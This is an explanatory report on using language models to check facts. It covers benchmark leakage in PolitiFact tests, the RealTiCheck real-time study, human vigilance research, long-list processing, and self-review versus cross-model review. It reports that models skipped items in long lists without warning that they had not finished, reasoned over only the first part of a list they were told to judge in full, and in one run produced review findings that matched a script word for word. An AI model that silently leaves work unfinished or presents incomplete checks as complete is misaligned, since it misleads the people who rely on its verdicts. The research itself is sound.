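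The two GPT models in the study cited PolitiFact most, and often cited other fact-checking sites, the Associated Press and CNN. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary of the study, NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites, rated nearly 99% of the sources as generally credible. The sources also leaned left, even when PolitiFact was excluded. The measure of political leaning was based on whether Democrats or Republicans shared a site's links on Twitter, so it describes the site's audience, not its accuracy. The lean could still matter to a publisher whose readers distrust those outlets.

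### Better checking, or a copy of the answer?

The summaries raised macro-F1 by an average of 233%, and DeVerna and colleagues concluded that models are limited mainly by "whether they have access to the right information in the first place."

The 233% is an average of relative gains, so models that started near zero raise it. One of the Llama models went from 15% to 66%, a gain of 351% when calculated from the unrounded scores, while GPT-4o with search went from 76% to 92%, a gain of 21%. More importantly, every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets. The right summary was among the six for 98% of the claims, so a program that could identify it and copy the verdict would have scored close to 98%.

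The models did worse than that. GPT-4o with the summaries matched 86% of the ratings. When it chose a rating, it almost always chose PolitiFact's, so most of its misses came from answering "not enough information" when it had the right summary. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, matched only 41%. In the rare cases where the right summary was missing, the models often gave a rating anyway.

The rating scale affected even the best result, which came from GPT-4o with both search and summaries. The model gave a different verdict from PolitiFact on about 490 claims, and PolitiFact had rated roughly 60% of those Pants on Fire. GPT-4o seems to have rated most of these False, agreeing that they were untrue and differing only on whether they were ridiculous.

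The experiment therefore shows that models can find and apply an existing verdict, but it is a weak test of whether they can weigh evidence and reach a verdict themselves. Deka and Singh's results on health claims support the researchers' conclusion more strongly, because the models did much better with the right evidence than with search results.

A newsroom could still use a database of old verdicts to recognise claims that somebody has already checked, because politicians repeat themselves and viral posts come back. But the database covers only a tiny part of what people say. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) puts the output of the world's roughly 400 fact-checking organisations at about 110,000 checks a year.

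A fact-checker's article reveals its verdict in many places, so removing the verdict from the end of each summary would not be enough to make the test fair. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) addressed this with a test set called Politi-Fact-Only, which holds about 3,000 PolitiFact claims with their evidence and merges the Pants on Fire rating with False. The researchers removed by hand whatever the fact-checkers had added after the claim appeared, including ratings, definitions of the ratings, and remarks that imply a claim is false without saying so, such as "but this photo doesn't show it".

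The remaining evidence is closer to what a checker has on the day somebody makes a claim. The task is still easier than real fact-checking, because a professional who already knew the answer chose the evidence. The model doesn't have to find it or decide which parts matter.

A model may also do well just by learning how false claims tend to be worded. Fact-checkers pick statements that look doubtful, and PolitiFact had rated 45% of the claims in DeVerna and colleagues' test False or Pants on Fire. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) tested how much wording alone helps BERT, an early language model, on claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. Where the evidence didn't reveal the verdict, a version that saw only the claim did better than one that saw only the evidence. On PolitiFact claims, the evidence was much more useful than the wording.

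Newer test sets still have this problem. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) tested models on AVeriTeC, a widely used collection of real-world claims, and in one set-up the best results came from giving the model only the claim, without any evidence. A good score on old claims is therefore weak evidence that a model can check new ones.

### Claims less than a day old

One way to avoid these problems is to test systems on claims too new to have a published verdict. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) did this in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* with RealTiCheck, a system they built from language models and web search. Over six days, seven professional fact-checkers judged 174 claims that were less than 24 hours old, using the evidence available at the time. The researchers then compared these verdicts with RealTiCheck's.

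*AI szuka dowodów dla dziennikarzy. Jak wypadła w teście?* (2026), an article on the study by the Polish fact-checking site Sprawdzam To, explains how RealTiCheck works. The system writes five search questions for each claim, to find evidence both for and against it, and takes the first ten results for each question. It splits the articles into short passages and looks for relevant ones. If a large enough share of the evidence supports the claim, the system labels the claim "supported", and otherwise "not supported". Deepak Kumar, one of the researchers, stressed that these labels are not verdicts of true or false.

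Two professionals checked each of the 174 claims. They disagreed on 47 of them (27%), so a third had to decide. Their 73% agreement is not very high for a question with two possible answers, since two people who each marked 70% of the claims as supported at random would agree on 58% of them (0.7² + 0.3²).

Such comparisons between professionals are rare, because fact-checking organisations seldom pick the same claims. Arya and colleagues cite a finding that only 6.5% of claims overlapped between Snopes and PolitiFact from 2016 to 2022. Most tests against published verdicts therefore compare a model's answers with the opinion of a single organisation, and nobody knows how often another would have disagreed.

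RealTiCheck's results depend on how much of the evidence must support a claim before the system accepts it. At a threshold of 75%, the professionals agreed with 88% of its "supported" verdicts. Lowering the threshold to 25% made the system accept more claims, and its F1 for supported claims was 83%. On claims where the first two professionals had agreed, its F1 was 87%.

The university said in a press release that RealTiCheck's verdicts matched the fact-checkers' 87% of the time. Sprawdzam To noted that the release doesn't explain how the university calculated this, and pointed to a similar figure in the paper, an F1 score of 87%. That score isn't a rate of agreement, and it covers only the 127 claims that the professionals found easier to settle.

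The Polish site also pointed to a much worse result for RealTiCheck's "not supported" verdicts, which mean that it found no support for a claim. At one setting, the professionals disagreed with about 70% of these verdicts, though they agreed with 84% of the "supported" ones.

These two figures also make the F1 scores look less impressive. The professionals found support for 84% of the claims in one group and about 70% in the other, so the share across all the claims must lie between those two numbers. A program that always answered "supported", without searching for anything, would then have an F1 between about 82% and 91%. RealTiCheck's 83% is near the bottom of that range.

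The system helped a little with prioritizing claims. About 30% of the claims it marked "not supported" lacked support, compared with 16% of the others. An editor with limited time would therefore do better to start with the claims marked "not supported", though most of them will turn out to be fine. The others still need review before they are printed.

Arya and colleagues suggest a strict setting for routine work and a lenient one for emergencies, when the system should find as many supported claims as possible. Publishers should be careful with this advice, because a lenient setting also lets more unsupported claims through.

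RealTiCheck is a better test of what a newsroom needs than the PolitiFact studies, because the system and the professionals checked the same unsettled news at the same time. But it covered only 174 claims from six days, so one big story could have had a large effect on the results.

### Why models get claims wrong

Most of the failures begin with the search. On older test sets, Arya and colleagues found that RealTiCheck's macro-F1 rose by 5.9% when it used only mainstream news as evidence, by 14.7% when it used only relevant documents, and by 19.1% when it did both. The system evidently judged claims better once someone had removed irrelevant pages.

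A relevant page can also fail to settle the claim. The RealTiCheck team found cases where a passage supported only part of a claim. Sprawdzam To gives the example of a claim about how many people attended a protest, for which the system finds an article that confirms the protest took place but doesn't mention the number. A hurried person could also overlook this, but someone looking for the number will usually notice that it's missing.

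This may also explain why a simple majority vote among the pieces of evidence often worked badly for RealTiCheck. Most articles about a protest, for example, don't give the attendance. If the system counts each as failing to support a claim about turnout, they will outvote the one article that has the figure.

In one test on claims from news reports, giving models search results greatly reduced the number of claims they could not assess but also increased the number of wrong verdicts, partly because some pages were irrelevant or low-quality. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 claims without search and gets 15 of them wrong, then answers 90 with search and gets 25 wrong. Search has added 20 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. Reviewers may miss the added errors, because they would have looked at claims marked "cannot tell" but may never look at claims that come with a confident verdict and links.

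Better searching can prevent some of these mistakes. In *ClaimCheck*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2025) built a checker that plans its queries, summarises what it finds and can then search again. It ran on a model with only 4 billion parameters but reached 76.4% accuracy on AVeriTeC, higher than earlier systems built on GPT-4o and on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

No procedure can find a document that doesn't exist yet. Sprawdzam To describes a rumour that a bridge has closed, which the authorities confirm an hour later. A checker that reports "no support" before the confirmation is correct at the time, but its verdict soon becomes misleading. Sometimes the document exists but the checker looks in the wrong place. If a journalist limits RealTiCheck to a few news sites, it will miss a statement on an official website until one of those sites mentions it. A professional would phone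 the authority or check its website.

In the same test on news reports, models did better on national and international stories than on local ones, and better on fixed facts than on changing ones. The researchers suspected that the training data contained more about the bigger stories and the fixed facts. The models were also better at confirming true claims than at catching false ones, although catching false claims matters more to a publisher.

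Vague wording causes a different kind of failure, which more evidence doesn't resolve. Former US vice president Mike Pence claimed that American abortion law is "more aligned with China and North Korea than with Western nations in Europe." PolitiFact rated this Mostly False. Checking the claim requires deciding which features of the law count and which European countries to compare. A model and a professional can read the same laws, choose differently and reach different ratings. The model's reasons are then more useful to an editor than its verdict.

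Claims from the Global South probably suffer from several of these problems. Where fewer news sites and fact-checkers cover a country, a search will find less, and some of what it finds will be in languages that the models handle less well. The main tests described here can't show how much this reduces accuracy. PolitiFact covers American politics, and Arya and colleagues tested RealTiCheck on English claims with American sources. Sprawdzam To notes that nobody knows how well it would handle Polish news, and Poland has far more online media than many poorer countries. A newsroom in Nairobi or Dhaka should therefore test a checker on its own stories before relying on it. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* could support broader comparisons because it includes 61,500 fact-checked claims in 30 languages, some of them from after the tested models' training ended.

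## Long lists: tired people and models that skip items

DeVerna and colleagues gave each model one claim at a time, but a publisher usually has a long list. Many people expect a human checker to get tired and do worse on claim 280 than on claim 10. Language models don't get tired, but they can also do worse on long lists, partly because they skip items.

### How attention fades

People who watch for something rare miss more of it as time passes. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Research on it began during the Second World War, when radar operators missed more signals as their watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two steps instead of one. Their detection rate fell by 10% to 15% in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly.

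*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, feedback on performance, or even a telephone call could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be more attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second pause every five minutes made the decline much smaller. On demanding tasks, the decline can start within five minutes, according to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*.

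People may miss more signals because they get worse at telling real signals from harmless ones, or because they become more reluctant to report anything. For example, a fact-checker who has found nothing wrong in 50 claims may want stronger evidence before flagging the 51st. Of the two causes, only reluctance also reduces false alarms.

Researchers have argued since the 1960s about which of these explains the decline. See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 experimental conditions and found a loss of discernment in the vast majority. Thomson and colleagues objected that people in many modern experiments make almost no false alarms from the start. When these people become more reluctant to flag items, their false alarms can hardly fall, so the only visible change is more misses, which looks like lost discernment.

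To test this, Thomson and colleagues showed people a series of words and asked them to respond to the names of four-legged creatures. Most of the other words named everyday objects, but one group also saw the names of creatures without four legs, which led to more false alarms. When the researchers compared only the responses to the two kinds of creature, people had become more reluctant to respond over time but no worse at telling the two kinds apart. Klein and Feltmate accept that some of the measured loss of discernment is an illusion of this kind, but they don't think all of it is.

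Expectations may explain some of the reluctance. Klein and Feltmate describe a theory that people start out expecting too many signals and respond less often as they learn how rare signals are. If this also happens in fact-checking, a few planted errors in a long list might keep a checker alert. Airport security already does something similar by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays that staff examine.

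### Long sessions at work

Laboratory observers know that nobody will be hurt if they miss a jump of the clock hand. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, but only four took place in real working conditions, and their results were mixed. Wartime radar operators got worse after 30 to 45 minutes, but a later study of 16 radar operators found no decline. Baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour detected as many fake weapons as those who stopped after 20 minutes. In Norway, radiologists found slightly fewer cancers as they worked through a batch of mammograms.

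Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then studied 360 experts who examined the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The researchers compared cases by how many the expert had read since their last break of at least 20 minutes. The experts found cancers at the same rate up to the 200th case, which took most of them more than two hours to reach. They also got faster, from an average of 74 seconds per case at the start to 55 seconds at the 200th.

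False alarms did become less common during a session. The experts called back 4.7% of women for further tests at the start and 3.2% by the 200th case, without missing more cancers. After a break of 20 minutes or more, they called back more women again but did not find more cancers. The same pattern appeared when two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, so it was not due to easier cases coming later.

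This is probably because the experts became more reluctant to call women back. In England this seems to have done no harm, because the experts were so cautious at first that the women they later stopped calling back were mostly healthy. In Norway, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but the number of cancers found also fell by 5%. Growing reluctance can therefore save work, but in some places it also causes missed errors.

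Fact-checking is more like reading mammograms than watching a clock, because each claim waits until the checker is ready and the checker can usually decide when to take a break. The laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how much fatigue matters. But everything a radiologist needs is in the images, whereas a fact-checker has to find the evidence. A tired fact-checker may stop at the first page that seems to agree with the claim, and the mammogram study can't show how often that happens.

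### People who check documents

Closer evidence comes from data extraction for systematic reviews, which bring together all the studies on a medical question. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, gathered research on how often people make mistakes in it. In one project, a statistician found errors in half of the reviews checked. Another project compared reviews that had used the same eight studies and found error rates of 8% to 42%, depending on the review and the result.

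Experience hardly reduced errors. Horton and colleagues (2010) gave the same kind of work to people with little, moderate and substantial experience, and all three groups had error rates of around 25%. The least experienced group differed mainly in taking longer.

A second person helps, but it matters how the two divide the work. Buscemi and colleagues (2006) compared two methods on 30 clinical trials. In one, a person copied out the data and a colleague verified it. In the other, two people copied out the data independently and then compared results. The independent pairs made fewer errors but took 49 minutes longer on average. Mathes and colleagues put the difference in errors at 21.7%, but they call this both a relative difference and a difference in risk, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

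The difference may arise because a verifier sees the first person's answer before looking at the source and accepts it too easily. If so, a publisher might have a second checker work without seeing the first one's verdicts, at least on the most important claims. But in Buscemi and colleagues' study, the extra errors barely changed the reviews' overall results, so the more expensive method isn't always worth it.

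Published papers also contain many errors that somebody could have caught by reading the cited source. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 references to earlier work in medical texts. Of these references, 16.9% misrepresented the source and 8.0% did so seriously. In one minor case, an author wrote of "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A paper that cites 30 sources refers to them about 47 times, so on average it would contain about eight such errors, nearly four of them serious. The error rate hasn't improved since the 1980s.

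Of the 16 studies that examined whether papers with more references have a higher error rate, 14 found no such link. This is only weak evidence that long lists don't tire authors, because authors write a paper over weeks or months, not in one sitting.

Screening is another repetitive task in systematic reviews. People read thousands of short summaries and decide which studies deserve a closer look. For *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (2020), Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues examined 25 reviews in which two people had screened every summary. They compared each person's decisions with the final list of included studies and found an error rate of 10.8%.

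That figure overstates the screeners' mistakes, because it counts an error whenever a screener kept a study for a closer look and the team later rejected it. At least about three quarters of the errors must have been cautious decisions like these. Only 5.5% of the studies reached the final list, and at least one of the two screeners had accepted each of them, so wrongful rejections made up at most about 2.7% of all decisions.

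Wrongful rejections can still be a serious problem when nobody checks them. Across the ten reviews in *Decoding semi-automated title-abstract screening*, a screener working alone would have missed between 0% and 43% of the studies that the team finally included. List length doesn't seem to explain the difference. The workload figures imply that the worst result came from the shortest list, with about 1,300 screening decisions. On the two longest lists, with more than 22,000 decisions each, the screener would have missed 3% and 0%. The reviews covered different subjects, so this comparison can't rule out fatigue, but something else clearly mattered more.

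None of these studies measures how a fact-checker's accuracy changes as they work down a list. They do show that people make many mistakes when working with documents, even when they show no sign of being tired. A publisher that gave its checkers more breaks would probably still see most of these errors.

### Many items in one context

A model can have trouble with a long list even if every item on it is easy. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, tested sixteen models on eight simple tasks, such as counting positive film reviews or odd numbers. They kept only the items that every model got right when given each one separately. They then put between 2 and 2,000 of these into one context and asked for a total.

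The models did slightly worse with about 20 to 100 items, and much worse above 200. With 1,000 items or more, no model gave the right total more than 40% of the time, and with 2,000 items they all fell below 20%. GPT-5 did best, with 82% of its totals correct across all list lengths, compared with 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These results exaggerate the problem, because a single mistake can make a total wrong. Suppose a model judges 99% of items correctly, regardless of the list's length. It would get all of 20 items right 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), but all of 100 items right only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Even a model that made one mistake in every 1,250 items would get all of 2,000 items right only about 20% of the time. So some of the collapse would have happened even if the models had judged each item as well in a long list as in a short one.

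But the models also made far more mistakes than that. In another version of the test, twelve of them had to give an answer for every item before the total. When they got any items wrong, Grok 4 Fast got 117 wrong on average, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got only five or six wrong. The models also made mistakes adding up their answers, even when all the answers were right.

This version of the test is closer to fact-checking, where a publisher wants a verdict on every claim. The models left items out in 171 of 4,620 runs, or about 4%, nearly all of them with lists of 500 items or more. The model suggested splitting the list into batches in only 27 of those runs, and in most it gave no warning that it had not finished. A publisher can easily catch missing verdicts by counting them with ordinary software, but wrong verdicts are harder to spot because they look like correct ones.

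Chen and colleagues also tested whether models did worse because of the number of items or the length of the text. Adding irrelevant sentences such as "The grass is green" to make each item more than twice as long made little difference. Across all the tests, a model's success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with the length of the text, where −1 would mean that success always fell as the other number rose. Among lists with the same number of items, the correlation with length almost disappeared.

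A publisher may therefore get unreliable results from checking 300 claims in one context, even if they fit easily. Many models can accept the text of a whole book, but that capacity is a poor guide to how many separate judgments they can make reliably.

### Why the order of the list matters

If a model reads every item, the order of the list shouldn't affect the total. When Chen and colleagues shuffled their lists at random, the results hardly changed. But when they arranged the items deliberately in a second study, *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, October 2026), order made a very large difference.

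The researchers gave fifteen models lists of 2,000 items and asked which of two groups, such as positive and negative film reviews, had more items in the list. Every list had 1,100 items from the larger group and 900 from the smaller one. The researchers put the same items in seven orders, for example with the larger group at the start, in the middle or at the end.

Two of the models rarely gave a usable answer. For the other thirteen, accuracy fell by 40 to about 90 percentage points from the best order to the worst. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap. The models generally did best when the larger group came first, and more than half of them did worst when it was in the middle. Order had some effect even with only 100 items.

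This test is more convincing than the one with exact totals, because a few misjudged items can't change the answer. A model that judged only 90% of the items correctly would, on average, count 1,080 in the larger group and 920 in the other. If its mistakes were independent, its chance of picking the wrong group would be about one in a billion. So when models got the answer wrong, they must usually have skipped items, added them up incorrectly, or made many mistakes of the same kind.

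The models' written reasoning suggests that they skipped items. Chen and colleagues read the reasoning behind all 222 wrong answers from four of the models. In 72% of these cases, the model mainly discussed items from the start of the list and usually stopped within the first 200, although it had been told to judge every item. The models mentioned nearly all the items in lists of 100 or 200, but fewer than a fifth in lists of 2,000.

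The four models did much better when they worked through the whole list. In tests with 2,000 items, their reasoning mentioned every item in only 30 of 822 usable runs, and they answered correctly in 29 of those. When they mentioned less than a quarter of the items, they were right about 70% of the time. A model can take account of an item without mentioning it, but Chen and colleagues also measured how much each item influenced the answers of three other models, and found that items in the middle generally had less influence than those at the beginning and end.

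Skipping also explains why random shuffles had so little effect. Suppose a person reads only the first 200 of the 2,000 items and guesses from those which group is larger. If the list is in random order, the first 200 will resemble the rest, and the guess will be right about 92% of the time. The guess will always be right if the larger group comes first and always wrong if it comes last. Reshuffling a random list only gives the person another fair sample. In the study that asked for exact totals, skipping part of the list would usually make the answer wrong in any order, so shuffling made little difference there either.

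The claims in real articles aren't in random order. A long report might start with well-known background and leave its most doubtful statistics for later chapters. A model that checks the first part carefully and then declares the whole report accurate would miss the claims that most needed checking.

The researchers tried warning three models not to rely on a sample, suggesting that they count in batches, and having them write their own instructions first. None of these improved accuracy consistently. When one model got five times as much room for its reasoning, it gave a usable answer more often, but the order of the list still mattered a great deal.

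Neither study shows how badly a verification agent would do on a list of 2,000 claims. The models had no tools, whereas an agent might write a short program to go through the items one by one. The models also had to give a single answer about the whole list, while an agent normally gives a verdict and reasons for each claim, which makes skipping harder. But the items were far easier to check than most factual claims, because the models didn't have to search for evidence. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, which may get through more items before they start to skip.

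### Evidence in the middle of a long text

A model can also overlook evidence when it checks only one claim. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave five open models a claim and the evidence needed to settle it. They placed this evidence at eleven points in irrelevant text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. The whole context was between about 2,000 and 16,000 tokens, or up to roughly 12,000 words.

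The models were generally less accurate with longer texts, and when the evidence was in the middle rather than at the start or end. The table shows results for three of the models on a set of claims, half true and half false, with evidence from Wikipedia. Ranges run from the result at the worst text length to the result at the best.

| Model | Claim only | Claim and evidence, no other text | Evidence at the start | Evidence in the middle | Evidence at the end |
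|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 82% | 69–75% | 52–63% | 67–76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 82% | 83–84% | 71–83% | 79–82% |
| Qwen3 32B | 64% | 82% | 80–84% | 76–83% | 70–81% |

In the worst case, the smallest model was right 52% of the time, which is barely better than chance and worse than it did with no evidence at all. The larger models did much better, and Qwen3 32B was nearly as accurate with the evidence in the middle of the text as with the evidence alone, except at one text length. All five models are small or old by late-2026 standards, so the best current models probably lose less accuracy.

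Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that extra text did little harm, but they had marked that text as irrelevant, and each item was still next to its own padding. Bernardelle and colleagues' models had to find one unmarked block of evidence in a long text about something else, which is closer to what happens when an agent opens a long web page where only one paragraph matters.

An agent can reduce the problem by picking out the relevant passages before it gives a verdict, but it may leave out a sentence that changes their meaning, such as a footnote limiting a figure to part of the country. A safer method is to put the most relevant passages at the top and keep the full page available for a second look.

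### What one claim per context costs

If each claim has its own context, the model no longer has to keep track of the list. Ordinary software sends out the claims one by one and counts the verdicts, so the model can't skip the last hundred or judge them by the first. Chen and colleagues did not test this remedy, but they used only items that every model had judged correctly when given each one separately. A program that sent out the items one at a time and added up the answers should therefore have got nearly all of the totals right.

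Separate contexts don't help when the search fails or when the evidence is in the middle of a long document. They also make it harder to notice that two claims conflict. For example, an article might give a city's population as 1.2 million in one paragraph and 1.4 million in another, because its sources draw the city's boundary differently. Two separate checks could pass both figures. To deal with this, a publisher can have a model reread the whole article, looking only for contradictions.

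The main drawback of checking claims one at a time is the price. Huang and colleagues' agent was about seven percentage points more accurate when it checked claims separately instead of in groups of ten, but each claim cost $0.95 more. For a report with 300 claims, separate checks would cost about $285 more and produce about 21 more correct verdicts. That is roughly $13 for each extra correct verdict, about what a specialist's work on one claim cost in that study. That is worth paying if one of those errors could lead to a lawsuit or a public correction, but perhaps not for a list of minor details.

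Separate checks need not take longer, because a publisher can run many of them at the same time. A single session works through its list in order, so it may finish later. A publisher on a tight budget could check the most important claims separately and the rest in small groups, with software to make sure every claim gets a verdict.

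## Whether a fresh context makes a better checker

Giving each claim its own context stops a model from skipping items in a long list. A fresh copy of a model has the same training and the same gaps in its knowledge as the copy that wrote the text, so using one is not like bringing in a different person. Many people still expect the fresh copy to judge the text more strictly, because it can't see how the text came about and has no earlier reasoning to stick to. Magazines don't let writers check their own articles for much the same reason.

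### Hiding the draft

The idea dates from a time when most chatbots couldn't search the web. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had Llama 65B, an early open model, check its own answers from memory. The model wrote a draft, listed questions that would test the facts in it, answered those questions, and then revised the draft. In their example of why this might work, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York, but correctly answered Chicago when asked separately where she was born.

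The researchers varied what the model could see while it answered the check questions. This table shows the share of items in the final answer that were correct:

| Task | No check | Draft in view | Draft hidden, questions together | Draft hidden, each question alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of people by profession and birthplace | 17% | 29% | 36% | 32% |
| Lists based on Wikipedia categories | 12% | 15% | 21% | 22% |
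| Biographies | 56% | 61% | not tested | 64% |

Hiding the draft from the model helped on every task. Dhuliawala and colleagues think a model that can see the draft tends to repeat its mistakes. Giving each question its own context made little further difference on the list tasks.

The largest gain on the biographies, from 64% to 71%, came from an extra step in which the model compared each answer with the draft and noted any conflict. So the model recalled facts better without seeing the draft, but then needed it to find the conflicts.

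The checks also removed some correct answers. When the model answered the questions together without seeing the draft, the average number of wrong names in a birthplace list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the average number of correct names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. The researchers call that loss relatively small, though it is about a third of the correct names.

The wording of the questions also mattered. On the Wikipedia lists, 22% of items were correct with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. The researchers noticed that models tend to agree with a claim in a yes-or-no question, whether or not it is true. This is a problem for fact-checking in a fresh context because the checker still sees the claim. An agent may get a more accurate answer by asking "When did the Golden Gate Bridge open?" than "Did the Golden Gate Bridge open in 1937?"

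A model that checks itself from memory can also confirm its own mistakes, as *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out. In the 2023 tests, a system with web search still did better on the rarest facts.

### Mistakes in a model's own text

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) provides stronger evidence that models overlook their own mistakes. Tsui showed models the same error either as part of their own answer or as text from somebody else. Across 14 open models, the "blind spot" averaged 64.5%. Roughly speaking, when a model could correct an error in someone else's text, it failed to correct the same error in its own answer nearly two thirds of the time.

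*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which would leave it at about 7%. This much simpler remedy weakens what otherwise seems a strong argument for a fresh context, where the text no longer looks like the model's own. The models already had the information needed to correct the error and could use it in the same context once something interrupted them. None of the 14 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, so the result may not apply to the best current models.

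### Four ways to review the same texts

Asking a model to review its work also interrupts it, so same-session review may work better than the blind spot suggests. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all written in Korean by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. For instance, one script credited OpenAI with a technical standard that came from Anthropic, Claude's developer, and a function for counting business days included Saturdays.

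The same model then reviewed the texts under four conditions, three times each:

| Review | What the model could see | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The text only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The conversation that produced the text | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The text and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
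| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

A fresh session did clearly better than a second review in the same session, but it beat a single same-session review by only 1.5 points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26).

Song first reported that fresh sessions beat all three alternatives, but that result came from the first of the three runs. Fresh sessions had an F1 of 37.2% in that run, then 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two. Song later excluded one of the same-session runs because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the results file, so nobody could confirm that they came from a real review. That run scored only 19.4%, and including it would have made the advantage of a fresh session look statistically significant.

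Even the comparison with a second same-session review is uncertain, because the findings from the fresh sessions were in English and those from the same-session reviews were in Korean. Song's software relied partly on matching words with a Korean answer key, so it may have missed some correct findings in English. But the model may also review better in English.

All four scores are very low. On average, a fresh session found 1.4 of the five errors in a text and reported 3.1 other problems. The software counted anything outside the answer key as a false alarm, so some of these may have been real faults. Many of the planted errors, such as missing features or instructions that a reader might misunderstand, had little to do with facts. Fresh sessions found 48% of the factual errors, and single same-session reviews found 50%.

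Song also used fresh sessions to check the paper itself. The first found 15 errors, including numbers in the summary that didn't match the tables. Another focused on the references and found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 entries. The first published version still credited Tsui with two figures that don't appear in Tsui's paper. Song corrected this after checking every citation against its source. A fresh session that never opens the source has little chance of catching this kind of error.

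### A different model

Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), compared these reviews with reviews of the same texts by models from other companies. It also measured the overlap between pairs of reviews, which is the number of errors both reviews found divided by the number found by at least one. The overlap was 52% between two fresh Claude sessions and 60% between a fresh session and a same-session review. If the original conversation had kept Claude from noticing particular errors, the second figure should have been lower than the first.

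Changing the model made more difference. A fresh Claude session had an overlap of 46% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 37% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, though part of the gap may only reflect how many errors each model found. In the first run, one fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (57%) and missed 65, while two fresh Claude reviews together found 64 (43%).

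GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. On the 29 texts with complete results, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song also ran a small test with errors in 12 news articles, where three fresh Claude reviews together found 56% of the errors, three GPT-5.4 reviews found 77%, and all six found 86%.

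Song's software also attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from other companies' reviewers to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer wrongly said that a feature or tool didn't exist. A quick search could probably have settled most of them.

### When the reviewer is too strict

Models aren't always lenient when they check their own work. In Tanveer (2026), *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, answered 52 of 100 olympiad mathematics problems correctly. A reviewer then saw each problem and the last part of the solution, and accepted or rejected the answer. After a rejection, the original model read the criticism and could revise its answer once.

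One reviewer was the same model, which again saw only the problem and the solution. The others were gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Correct after revision (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 |
| Same model | 41 | 18 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0 | 52 |

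The same model caught the most errors but also rejected 35% of the correct answers. Only gpt-oss-20b produced a statistically significant improvement in the final answers. This doesn't establish that it was the better choice, because the direct difference between 64 and 58 could be due to chance (p = 0.238). The test included only one capable model from another family, so the results can't show whether gpt-oss-20b did well because it came from a different family or because it was better at mathematics.

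The same-model reviewer would have caused more errors if the original model had always accepted its verdicts. The reviewer rejected 18 correct answers. The original model kept 15 of them and changed the other three to wrong answers.

A publisher might still prefer the stricter, same-model reviewer if a person settles each objection, because a false alarm then takes some time to check but doesn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. That reviewer missed 7 of the 48 wrong answers, while gpt-oss-20b missed 21, but a person would have to look at 59 objections instead of 28.

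### Why a second copy is not an independent witness

Suppose an agent passes a claim and a fresh copy of it passes the claim too. How reassuring that is depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. If each checker is wrong with probability e, and the correlation between their errors is r, the probability that both are wrong is

e² + r × e × (1 − e)

The first term is how often both checkers would be wrong if their errors were unrelated (r = 0). The second adds the overlap due to shared weaknesses. When r is 1, both checkers always fail on the same claims.

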